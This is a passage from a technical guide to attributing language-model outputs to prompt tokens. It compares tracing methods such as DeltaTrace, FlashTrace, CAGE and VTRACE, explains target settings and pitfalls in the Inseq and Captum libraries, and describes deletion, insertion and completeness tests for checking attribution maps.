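| Retrieval, eight values of one key | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Retrieval, two keys | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieval, four keys | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Retrieval, eight keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well. The test scores the full response, masks prompt tokens with the same end-of-text token as DeltaTrace, and ends with the fully masked prompt that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. DeltaTrace therefore splits up the same quantity that the test measures. FlashTrace starts from the answer and weights the reasoning by its importance to that answer, but the test also scores every reasoning token. This difference in targets may explain some of the gap on MATH, but the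 comparison doesn't show how much.

The variable-assignment task gives fairer evidence because DeltaTrace attributed only the answer there, and the score was the share of known relevant tokens each method found. DeltaTrace found 88% on average across four versions of the task, compared with 79% for Information Flow Routes and 77% for FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 85% of examples, compared with 75% for FlashTrace, but the older method AttnLRP did slightly better, at 88%.

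DeltaTrace's losses on retrieval with several keys are harder to explain. In the eight-key task, it ranked 14% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 8% for FlashTrace, yet had a worse deletion score. One possible reason is that DeltaTrace divides the effect of masking all the source tokens at once among those tokens. A token's share of that effect may not predict well what happens early in the deletion test, when most of the prompt is still there.

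Liang and colleagues also compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a recurrent memory. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE score on 9 of 13 tasks, but FlashTrace again had the lower score on all three tasks with several keys. The pattern appears in both models, so the newer method may not be better for every kind of prompt.

### Tracing through conversations and images

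In a long conversation, the intermediate text may be an earlier reply or the result of a software tool. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's assistant tells a customer that their insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution gave the highest score to a tool result confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. The claim was based on an earlier reply that combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record.

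Tokengeist attributes the claim to earlier turns of the conversation, selects the three highest-scoring turns and repeats the process for any that the assistant wrote. It stops at messages from the user and at standing instructions. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the assistant's request for that result and continues from there. On one set of customer-service conversations, this method raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scoring methods.

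The result shows that Tokengeist is good at recovering a plausible history of the information, which isn't necessarily the history of the model's computation. Language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with those answers, not with the model's internal causes. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, but other models did the attribution. Even a scorer that only compares meaning, using nothing from inside GPT-4.1, found 77% of the sources when applied repeatedly, up from 40%, though it identified the links between turns much less accurately.

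Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, apply path tracing to models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, sums over all paths as CAGE does, but multiplies each path by a factor that depends on its length and doesn't scale every row to sum to 1. In one example, a patch of the image showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct attribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by the sum of all its paths. The cap had slightly influenced many words of the reasoning, so no single path showed its importance. VTRACE also rescales the image and text scores to match the measured effects of masking each, because text tokens otherwise fill most of the top places. Yuan and colleagues report an 18.0% lower deletion score when ranking image and text tokens together.

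### Negative scores and scaled rows

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE clip negative scores to zero before following paths. Suppose erasure gives $p_1$ a score of 3.0 nats for a generated sentence and gives $p_2$ a score of −2.7, meaning that $p_2$ made the sentence much less likely. After clipping and scaling, $p_1$ has a score of 1 and $p_2$ has 0, as if $p_2$ were irrelevant. Clipping also removes influence that passes through two negative links. For example, a prompt token that makes a note less likely can make the answer more likely if the note makes that answer less likely.

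Walker and Ewetz defend clipping by arguing that negative scores make the sign of a path flip at each link and let large effects cancel. They tested clipping and row scaling on 100 MorehopQA examples for each of two models. With erasure on Qwen3-8B, the RISE score was 0.186 for CAGE, 0.212 without scaling and 0.214 with neither scaling nor clipping. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the scores were 0.139, 0.183 and 0.180. Scaling made a clear difference, but clipping made almost none once scaling was removed. With a method that combines attention and integrated gradients, removing scaling on Qwen3-8B instead lowered the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. They didn't report a version that kept negative scores and scaled the rows another way, so the case for clipping remains weak.

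Scaling helps because the number of paths grows very quickly with the length of the text. If 1,000 generated tokens lie between a prompt token and the answer, and every link has a score of 0.01, the direct influence is 0.01 but the total over all paths is about 210. Dividing each row by its sum prevents the total from growing this way.

CAGE has the same drawback as scaling each step of a response, which is that weak effects count as much as strong ones. In the concert example, it would pass 0.54 through $y_1$ to $p_1$ whether erasing the two prompt sentences had effects of 9 and 1 nats or 0.009 and 0.001 nats. An analyst can catch this by keeping the unscaled table and checking whether the important paths run through rows where the prompt had a measurable effect.

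### When the links don't join up

Multiplying the scores along a path assumes that influence passes through a note in fixed proportions. But a note can contain several pieces of information, and the answer may use only one. Suppose the model had written "The concert at the town hall ends at 21:00", taking the location from a third prompt sentence. The answer depends only on the time, but CAGE would divide the note's 0.6 among all three prompt sentences in proportion to their influence on the whole note, so the sentence giving the location would get some of the credit for "9 pm". Tracing individual tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the model's internal representation of a single token can also carry several kinds of information.

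The links can also overlap. As the previous section explained, a prompt token's direct score already includes influence that passes through the internal representations of fixed generated words. Erasing a generated word also removes its representation, so that word's score can include some of the same influence. Tracing then passes part of that influence back to the prompt a second time. The scaled scores still add up to 1, so the final map doesn't show the double counting.

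A traced score of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that a prompt sentence caused 64% of the answer. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation. Pan and colleagues say that FlashTrace measures how much information from a token reaches the explained span rather than the token's direct causal effect. They use deletion tests to show that the scores predict causal importance. Because those tests keep the whole response fixed, they can confirm that a prompt token supports the recorded text, but not that its influence on the answer passed through a particular note.

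### Editing the prompt and letting the model write again

A traced score concerns the one line of reasoning that the model happened to write. When an analyst edits the prompt and generates again, the model may reason differently. The probability of an answer $a$ after a prompt $x$ is a sum over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model could write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

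An edit to the prompt can change both factors for every $r$. In the concert example, suppose the model writes the correct note with a probability of 0.90 and then answers "9 pm" with a probability of 0.95. After any other note, it answers "9 pm" with a probability of only 0.02. The overall probability of "9 pm" is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.02 \approx 0.86.$$

Removing "and lasts two hours" lowers the probability of the correct note to 0.40 and the probability of "9 pm" after that note to 0.93. If the probability of "9 pm" without the correct note stays at 0.02, its overall probability falls by 0.47 to about 0.38. This drop, the traced score and DeltaTrace's target are not interchangeable: the drop is the effect of the edit on the answer, the traced score of 0.64 for the concert times is a share of attribution, and the 0.83 nats from DeltaTrace's target measure how much less likely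 this exact response became.

The differences can be larger when the prompt contains the same information twice. If another sentence says that the concert ends at 21:00, removing the duration may leave the answer unchanged in every new response. A method based on internal activity could still give the duration a high traced score, because the model used it in the recorded run. But a line that led the model to use one calculation method rather than another may have a low traced score, even though removing it could lead to entirely different reasoning.

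The analyst can test a link in the middle of a path by editing the model's notes. If the answer depends on the note in $y_1$, changing "21:00" to "22:00" there and letting the model continue should produce "10 pm". If the model still writes "9 pm", it has probably worked out the answer from the prompt again, and the answer didn't need the path through $y_1$, to which CAGE assigned 0.54.

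## Setting the target in Inseq and Captum

Most analysts compute attribution maps with a software library, which uses a default target if they don't set one. Inseq and Captum, two open-source Python libraries, have different defaults. Inseq attributes the probability of each generated token, while Captum attributes log-probability.

Defaults can change between versions. The Inseq settings below come from its September 2025 source code. Gitpedia dates version 0.7.0 to February 2026, so users of that version should check the default by printing the model's `default_attributed_fn_id`. The Captum settings come from its March 2026 documentation and, for some internal details, the source code of an earlier build. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* listed 0.9.0 as the latest release in July 2026.

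### The target option in Inseq

Inseq's `attributed_fn` option sets the target. It accepts the name of a built-in function or a function written by the user. Inseq's *Step Functions* lists 14 built-in functions, and these are the most useful as targets:

| Setting | Number explained |
|---|---|
| `probability` (default) | Probability of the generated token |
| `probability` with `logprob=True` | Its log-probability |
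| `logit` | Its raw logit |
| `entropy` | Entropy of the next-token distribution |
| `contrast_prob_diff` | Its probability minus the foil's |
| `contrast_logits_diff` | Its logit minus the foil's |

Some of the other names are misleading. `contrast_logits` (without "diff") is the foil's logit alone. `pcxmi` and `in_context_pvi` both subtract the generated token's log-probability from the foil's, so a token that favours the generated word gets a negative score. Inseq also computes `perplexity` by raising 2 to a power measured in nats, which gives 1.12 for *noir* instead of the correct 1.19. Choosing KL divergence causes an error unless `contrast_force_inputs` is turned on.

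A separate option, `step_scores`, accepts the same names but only displays the values beside the map. If an analyst enters `contrast_prob_diff` there and leaves `attributed_fn` unset, the map will still show attributions for plain probability, with contrastive scores beside it. The target also has no effect on some methods, such as the one in Inseq's *Attribution Methods* that returns the model's attention weights.

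Nguyen compared attribution scores and showed that converting logits to probabilities can change them. Inseq's tutorial defends the default by incorrectly saying that the conversion has no effect.

### Forced text and the generated prefix in Inseq

To explain a stored response, the user passes it to Inseq as `generated_texts`. For a decoder-only model such as GPT-2, which processes the prompt and response as one text, `generated_texts` must begin with the prompt, or Inseq stops with an error. For an encoder-decoder model, a type common in translation, it contains only the response, because a separate part of the network processes the source. The options `attr_pos_start` and `attr_pos_end` restrict the calculation to a span.

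For a contrastive target, the user supplies the foil text as `contrast_targets`. Inseq pairs the two texts token by token unless the user provides `contrast_targets_alignments`, a list of index pairs. For example, the original might be *Le chien est noir et vieux* and the foil *Le chien est blanc cassé et vieux*. Counting from 0 within the French text, *et* is token 4 in the original and token 5 in the foil, so the list needs (4, 5) and (5, 6) after the pairs (0, 0) through (3, 3). This leaves *cassé* out of the comparison. To include its probability, the analyst has to score *noir* and *blanc cassé* as whole phrases.

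The same default also treats the generated prefix differently in the two types of model. Inseq always attributes to the prefix in a decoder-only model, but in an encoder-decoder model it holds the prefix fixed unless the user turns on `attribute_target`. Identical settings can therefore produce a GPT-2 map that includes the prefix and a translation model map that leaves it out. Turning `attribute_target` off doesn't remove the prefix from the GPT-2 map, because Inseq ignores the option for decoder-only models.

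### Log-probability and its alternatives in Captum

`LLMAttribution`, one of Captum's two classes for language models, is for methods that change the prompt and rescore the response. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, its `attr_target` option can be `log_prob` (the default) or `prob`. Entropy, raw logits and contrasts aren't available.

The result normally contains one set of scores for the whole response and one for each response token. Lime and KernelShap, which fit a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, return only the scores for the whole response. Erasure, which Captum calls `FeatureAblation`, and the two Shapley methods return both.

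The token scores add up to the response scores with `log_prob` but not with `prob`, because Captum multiplies the token probabilities to get the response's probability. For example, if erasing a prompt word lowers the probability of each token in a two-token response from 0.5 to 0.25, the token scores are 0.25 each and add up to 0.5. The response score is 0.19, since the product falls from 0.25 to 0.06.

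`LLMGradientAttribution` is for gradient-based methods and has no target option. It computes a map for the log-probability of each response token and adds the maps. Captum's tutorial says integrated gradients is the only method the class supports, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* shows that version 0.8.0 added two more, including a version of gradient times input. Both classes return scores only for the prompt.

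If the user gives no target text, Captum has the model generate up to 25 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step, and explains that text. The map may therefore explain a response the user has never read, possibly one cut off mid-sentence. The result's `output_tokens` field contains the generated text.

### "He" or "she" in both libraries

In an example on Inseq's introductory page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, GPT-2 is forced to continue "The manager went home because" with "he was sick". The foil text replaces "he" with "she", and the target is `contrast_prob_diff`.

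Without that target, the two libraries would answer these questions about the same prompt:

| Call | Question |
|---|---|
| Inseq, decoder-only model | Which earlier tokens, in the prompt or the response, affected the probability of each response token? |
| Captum, with "he was sick" as the target | Which parts of the prompt affected the log-probability of "he was sick", and of each of its tokens? |
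| Captum, with no target text | Which parts of the prompt affected the log-probability of the text the model writes by default? |

Neither library's default asks why the model preferred "he" to "she". Suppose GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.10. Erasing "manager" changes these to 0.24 and 0.16, and erasing "because" changes them to 0.03 and 0.01. These invented figures give the following erasure scores for the pronoun:

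| Target | "manager" | "because" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "he" (Inseq default) | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Log-probability of "he" (Captum default) | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Difference in probability (`contrast_prob_diff`) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Difference in logits (`contrast_logits_diff`) | 0.69 | 0 |

The word "because" makes both "he" and "she" ten times as likely. "He" is three times as likely as "she" with or without it, so "because" doesn't favour "he". Only the difference in logits gives "because" a score of zero. The difference in probability, which the documentation uses, still ranks it first, so `contrast_logits_diff` is the better setting for explaining why "he" is more likely than "she".

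Captum users can get the same result by computing log-probability maps for "he" and "she" with the same baseline, then subtracting the "she" map from the "he" map. For "manager", this gives 0.22 − (−0.47), or 0.69.

Only the map for the pronoun is relevant to the question. The words "was" and "sick" are the same in both texts, so the difference at those steps should be zero or small. Scaling the scores at each step to the same total could make their maps look as important as the one for "he". Inseq's tutorial avoids this in its Italian example by weighting each map by the size of the difference it explains.

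### When the forced tokens are the wrong ones

A forced response can look identical to the generated one but contain different tokens. GPT-2, for example, has separate tokens for "he" with and without a space before it. Captum encodes the target text separately from the prompt, so if the target is "he was sick" without a leading space, Captum scores "The manager went home becausehe was sick". The usual sign is an extremely low probability for the first response token. The plot doesn't show the mistake because Captum removes leading spaces from its labels. Giving Captum the token IDs from the original generation instead of text avoids the problem.

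In Inseq, a space at the end of the prompt can cause a similar fault. GPT-2 encodes the space as a separate token when the prompt is tokenized alone, but usually joins it to the next word when the response follows. The boundary between prompt and response can then move by one token, so the analyst should check that the first explained token is the first word of the response.

Some tokenizers add a start-of-text token to every text. If it ends up in the target, the map partly explains why the model would start a new text in the middle of a sentence. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial removes this token with the `skip_tokens` option, which the current documentation no longer lists for this step. The user ayan-cpath had trouble with the option in version 0.7.0, and a contributor explained that the tutorial was for a newer version. The tutorial also silences the warnings Captum gives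 when decoding and re-encoding the response produces different tokens. It is better to leave those warnings on when copying the code.

When Captum erases a prompt token from a `TextTokenInput`, it replaces it with token 0 by default. In some vocabularies this is an "unknown" token, but in GPT-2's it is an exclamation mark, so the attribution map is based on comparing the original prompt with one that has "!" in place of the erased token. The user can choose another replacement.

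### A missing chat template

The input to a chat model should have special markers around each message. Neither library adds them to a plain text prompt, so the analyst must add them. Without the markers, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it, and a forced answer copied from a chat service may have a much lower probability than it had in that service. The attribution map would then explain how the model responds to a prompt the service never used.

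Adding the markers can introduce a second start-of-text token, since the template may contain one and the library's encoder may add another. Printing the encoded prompt shows both. In Captum, placing the markers in the fixed part of a `TextTemplateInput` keeps them from receiving attribution, because only the parts the user marks as variable get scores.

### An unwanted end token

When Captum generates the target itself and the model stops before the 25-token limit, the target includes the end token. The response score then includes the probability of stopping, but a score for the same words typed in by hand usually doesn't. The two maps can therefore differ even though the responses look identical. The map that includes the end token has an extra output token at the end. The analyst can remove this token before computing the map or, in Inseq, stop the attribution one position earlier.

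### A target left at its default

A saved map may not include the name of the target the analyst used. If an erasure score is above 1, the target wasn't probability, because a probability can't change by more than 1. For an Inseq map from a method without random sampling, the analyst can rerun the attribution with `attributed_fn` set to `probability`. If the scores match, the original run probably used the default.

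### Sampling settings that change the probabilities

Both libraries compute probabilities from the model's raw logits, without applying the settings used to sample its words. Temperature, for example, divides every logit by a fixed number before softmax. In the earlier French example, *noir* has a probability of 0.84, which rises to 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a chosen limit, and removes the rest. A limit of 0.9 removes *grand* and raises *noir* to 0.88.

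If the word appears more or less often in repeated samples than the library's probability predicts, that probability doesn't match the one used in sampling. Temperature can also change how prompt tokens rank when the target is a log-probability, because it changes how much each rival word counts. The ranking stays the same when the target is a difference between two logits, since temperature divides every score by the same number. An Inseq user can explain the probabilities used in sampling by writing a target function that applies the same settings.

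Sampling settings also affect which response the library explains. Inseq ignores them and displays a warning when the response is forced. In Captum, asking for 100 tokens instead of the default 25 replaces all the default generation settings, including the one that turns off random sampling. If the model's own settings allow sampling, each run may then explain a different response. Saving one response and forcing it in every run prevents this.

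## Testing and reporting an attribution against its target

An attribution map can be right for its own target and still fail a test that measures something else. Nguyen therefore says that a fair test should perturb only the eligible tokens, keep fixed whatever the attribution held fixed, and measure the change in the number that the attribution divided among them.

The usual tests are deletion and insertion. The comparisons of tracing methods relied on deletion. An insertion test starts with all eligible tokens masked and restores them in order from highest score to lowest, so a good ranking makes the target rise quickly.

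### A correct ranking that fails the wrong test

In the earlier example with the prompt "The manager went home because", the logit difference between "he" and "she" depended on "manager", which scored 0.69, but not on "because", which scored zero. Suppose erasing both words lowers the probability of "he" from 0.30 to 0.024 and that of "she" from 0.10 to 0.016.

The table compares the ranking that puts "manager" first with its reverse in two deletion tests. Each cell lists the values after zero, one and two deletions, followed by their average. A lower average is better.

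| Order of deletion | Probability of "he" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "manager", then "because" | 0.30, 0.24, 0.02 (average 0.19) | 1.10, 0.41, 0.41 (average 0.64) |
| "because", then "manager" | 0.30, 0.03, 0.02 (average 0.12) | 1.10, 1.10, 0.41 (average 0.87) |

When the test measures probability, the contrastive ranking does worse than a random order, which would average 0.15, but no order beats it when the test measures the logit difference. The map correctly shows which word favours "he" over "she", which the probability test doesn't measure.

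### The procedure for a token and for a span

To test an attribution for a single generated token, the analyst can follow these steps:

1. Store the prompt, the generated prefix, the explained token and any foil, and compute the target on the real input.
2. Rank the eligible tokens by their signed scores.
3. Remove the highest-ranked tokens in small groups. If the attribution held the prefix fixed, leave the prefix in place. If the prefix was eligible, remove its tokens when their turn comes.
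4. Compute the target again after each removal, for the same token and the same foil.
5. Repeat the test with random orders of the same tokens. A ranking with no real information still has a 1 in 6 chance of beating five random orders, but only a 1 in 51 chance of beating 50.

A test can also hold internal parts of the model fixed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) distinguishes tests that recompute attention after each perturbation from tests that keep the attention weights of the original run. An analyst who froze attention during the attribution should also freeze it in the test.

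The signs in step 2 are easy to overlook. When Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE, they followed most of Nguyen's rule by perturbing only image and question tokens, leaving out the chat template and keeping the generated reasoning fixed. But they ordered tokens by absolute score. This makes no difference to VTRACE, which clips negative scores. If a method keeps negative scores, the early steps of the test would remove tokens that opposed the response, which can raise the target and make a good map look bad.

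For a span, the analyst perturbs the prompt and uses forced scoring on the original response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure the top-k drop, which is the fall in the response's log-probability when they remove the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the input:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\neg K}),$$

where $K$ is the set of removed parts. In the translation example, removing "dog" gives a drop of 3.40 nats for *Le chien est noir*. If the model instead wrote a new sentence, it might produce *Le chat est noir*, with a log-probability close to that of the original. Comparing the two log-probabilities would suggest that "dog" hardly mattered.

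The top-k drop tests only the highest scores. To test the rest, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of parts, add up the scores of the parts that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities of the response. Using log-probabilities would give the same correlation, because it depends only on order. Their attribution method, AT2, is trained to predict the effects of such removals from attention weights. It matched methods that need many removals for every new example, so it is a good substitute that needs less computation. Because AT2's training used the same kind of measurement, this result isn't independent evidence that removal is the right way to measure influence.

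### How to remove a token

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the target may fall because the text is broken. *ICE* (2026) finds that test results depend on how the analyst removes tokens. Filling the gaps with retrieved tokens keeps the text more natural, but the new tokens may preserve some of the original information and make a good attribution look weak. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses counterfactual inputs to keep the altered text close to what the model normally sees. Analysts can also limit how much they remove. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which explains words that models write about images, measures the change in log-probability after removing only the top 10%, 20% and 30% of image regions.

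A sensible first test uses the same replacement as the attribution, such as zero embeddings, and a second test uses a different one. If the ranking passes only the first test, its success may depend on the attribution's replacement.

### What ReAGent's and Noiser's results support

Many published comparisons measure something other than the attribution target. ReAGent explains the probability of the generated word, but to compare it with seven other methods, Zhao and Shan used the Hellinger distance, which measures the change in the whole next-token distribution:

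$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\big)^2}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. Zhao and Shan used it because a perturbation often removed nearly all of the generated word's probability, which left little difference between good and bad maps.

The change can reverse a ranking. In the earlier drinks example, erasing "tired" lowered the probability of "coffee" by 0.24, and erasing "hot" lowered it by 0.02. But the Hellinger distances are 0.17 for "tired" and 0.28 for "hot". A method that correctly explained "coffee" would therefore score worse on Hellinger distance than one that ranked "hot" first.

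If the generated word has a probability of 1, the distance reduces to $\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{q_t}}$, where $q_t$ is the word's probability after the perturbation, so both measures rank the tokens in the same order. The mismatch should therefore matter less for prompts with one obvious answer than for open-ended writing, such as the biographies in one of Zhao and Shan's datasets.

Their tests have another problem, which Huang and Chan identified. Soft-NC randomly zeroes parts of the token embeddings, more for tokens with higher scores, and gives a better result the more the prediction changes. Soft-NS keeps more of the higher-scoring tokens and gives a better result the less the prediction changes. Suppose one method scores every token 0.9 and another scores every token 0.1. Neither method distinguishes between tokens, but the first would normally win both tests, because Soft-NC would remove 90%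 of the input and Soft-NS would keep 90%.

To equalise how much of the input the methods remove, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power that gives every method the same average score. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81 and 0.09 into 0.9 and 0.3, which raises their average from 0.45 to 0.6. After this correction, no method was consistently best on Soft-NS, while Huang and Chan's own method did well on Soft-NC. The corrected tests still use the Hellinger distance.

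*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used the same two tests for a method that adds noise to one embedding at a time. The noise is weak enough to leave the predicted word unchanged, and a token's score is the resulting fall in that word's probability. On short factual prompts, Noiser averaged 1.81 on a combined scale where 0 is as good as random, and erasure averaged 0.46. Erasure did better in another test, in which a larger model guessed the missing word from the top-ranked half of the prompt's words. It guessed correctly from 51% of erasure's selections and 45% of Noiser's. This test measures what a different model can infer from the words, so it doesn't show which method better explains the original model.

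These results support using ReAGent or Noiser to find tokens that affect a model's prediction as a whole. They don't show which method best explains the chosen word, and they are even weaker evidence about which best explains a contrast between two words. Showing either would require giving every method the same target and then measuring that target.

### Completeness as an arithmetic check

Without ranking the scores from integrated gradients, an analyst can also check them for completeness, which means that they sum to the change in the target between the baseline and the real input. The analyst must measure this change in the target's own units, such as nats for a log-probability, with the same tokens held fixed.

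Suppose *noir* has a log-probability of −0.17 nats with the real prompt and −3.17 with the baseline prompt, with *Le chien est* in place both times. The scores should add up to 3.00 nats, so if they add up to 2.70, they leave 10% unexplained. If an analyst mistakenly blanked the prefix as well, the baseline log-probability might be −9.17, and the same scores would appear to leave 70% unexplained.

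*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that if the target changes smoothly along the path, the unexplained amount is exactly the error in approximating the integral. Adding up the scores combines the separate integrals into one integral of the target's slope, whose exact value is the target's total change. Using more steps should therefore reduce the unexplained amount. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps and found that about 500 were enough for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. It used 1,000 for a Qwen model, whose results were less stable.

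Gradient times input and erasure don't satisfy completeness in general, so a shortfall in their totals is not a sign of error.

### When the routing jumps

Using more steps in integrated gradients may not help with a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its sub-networks. When the routing switches suddenly along the integration path, the output changes, but the gradients don't include that change. For example, let $f(x)$ be $x$ below 0.5 and $x + 1$ from 0.5 upwards. Between 0 and 1 the function rises by 2, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so integrated gradients accounts for only half the rise, however many steps it takes.

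To measure this effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, Nguyen recorded which sub-networks the model used for the real input and made it use the same ones along the whole path, while letting the weights that combine their outputs vary. At 200 steps, this cut the median unexplained share of the change in the logit from 47% to 17%, and the share fell on 57 of the 60 questions. A bug is an unlikely explanation, since the same code recovered the exact attributions on a linear model.

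Fixed routing also changes what the map explains. The attribution now describes a model that would keep using the same sub-networks if the prompt changed, which the real model would not do. Better sums alone are therefore not a good reason to switch to fixed routing when an analyst wants to know how the real model responds to changes in the prompt.

Nguyen's rankings were useful despite the large unexplained share. They beat random orders on 91% of the explained tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. The tests used five random orders and 12 perturbed positions. The unexplained share only weakly predicted how far a ranking beat random orders (correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

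Random orders are easy to beat, however, because many prompt tokens hardly affect the answer. Both the prompt and the prefix were eligible in these tests, so the results don't show how well a ranking of prompt tokens alone would do. Nguyen also attributed the logit, although he lists log-probability as the score for this kind of question. He doesn't say which of the two he measured in the tests, so it is unclear whether they fully met his own rule.

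### What a pass or a failure shows

Deletion and insertion can disagree even when both measure the right target. Suppose a prompt contains a question, states twice that Paris is the capital of France, and includes the instruction "Answer in one word". Both tests keep the question fixed and measure the probability that the answer begins with "Paris", which is 0.90 for the full prompt. Deleting one of the two statements leaves the probability at 0.90, while deleting the instruction lowers it to 0.50. When everything except the question is masked, restoring one statement raises the probability to 0.80, but restoring the instruction raises it only to 0.10. Deletion therefore ranks the instruction above the statement, and insertion reverses that order.

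Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between several common criteria, and argue that the purpose of the explanation should justify the choice of criterion. Someone who wants to stop an unwanted output by cutting a line from the prompt needs deletion, while insertion is more useful for finding a short passage that is enough to produce the answer.

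| Check | What a pass shows | What may cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores have the right total, though they may be on the wrong tokens. Giving the whole change to a comma would also pass. | Too few steps, a jump in routing, or the wrong units or baseline. The ranking may still be useful. |
| Deletion | Removing the top tokens lowers the target faster than removing random ones. | A poor ranking, a test of the wrong number, or other tokens that repeat the same information. |
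| Insertion | The top tokens raise the target quickly without the rest of the eligible input. | A poor ranking, a test of the wrong number, or top tokens that work only alongside lower-ranked ones. |

### Checking whether the top tokens survive another target

Often two or three targets are reasonable for the same question. In Nguyen's experiment, maps for log-probability and probability shared fewer than half of their top five tokens, so reporting only one map can make a finding look more certain than it is. The analyst should choose the alternative targets in advance, recompute the map for each, and report which top tokens appear in all of them. Only the target should change between maps. Switching from one word to a whole sentence, or from a fixed prefix to an eligible one, changes the question, and the top tokens may differ for that reason.

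In the earlier prompt about where Marie, a surgeon, works, the top three tokens for the log-probability of "hospital" might be "surgeon", "works" and "where". With "school" as the foil, "surgeon" would still rank first, but the scores for "works" and "where" would fall to nearly zero because those tokens make any workplace more likely. The analyst can report that the result for "surgeon" is stable and that the other two depend on the target.

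The choice of alternative targets depends on the attribution method. Under single-token erasure, probability and log-probability always put signed scores in the same order, so comparing log-probability with a contrast is more informative than comparing it with probability. For integrated gradients, the analyst should repeat the original map with more steps before comparing targets. If the extra steps replace two of the top five tokens, a similar difference between targets may be numerical error. Averaging the maps for different targets would not help, since their scores can be in different units.

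### A reporting template

A short table can record the target, the other choices behind a map, and the results of the checks. This one is for *noir* in the translation example and uses invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Given *Le chien est*, which prompt words account for *noir*? |
| Prompt and response | "Translate to French: The dog is black"; *Le chien est noir* |
| Generation process | Left to right, most probable token at each step |
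| Explained span | *noir* |
| Target | Log-probability of *noir*, −0.17 nats |
| Held fixed | *Le chien est*, punctuation and chat-template tokens |
| Eligible tokens | The seven words of the prompt |
| Method | Erasure, replacing one word at a time with a padding token |
| Result | "black" 2.64 nats, "French" 0.05, all others 0 |
| Deletion test | Removing the top two words together lowers the target by 2.80 nats, compared with an average of 0.77 over all 21 pairs |
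| Completeness | Does not apply to erasure |
| Other target | Logit difference from *blanc*: "black" 3.61, "French" 0 |
| Not covered | Why the model wrote *Le chien est*, including the effect of "French" on the choice of language |

The deletion test here removes two words because removing only "black" would repeat the calculation that produced its score. For integrated gradients, the method entry should also give the baseline and the number of steps, and the completeness entry should give the unexplained amount in nats. For a mixture-of-experts model, the entry for what was held fixed should state whether that includes the routing.
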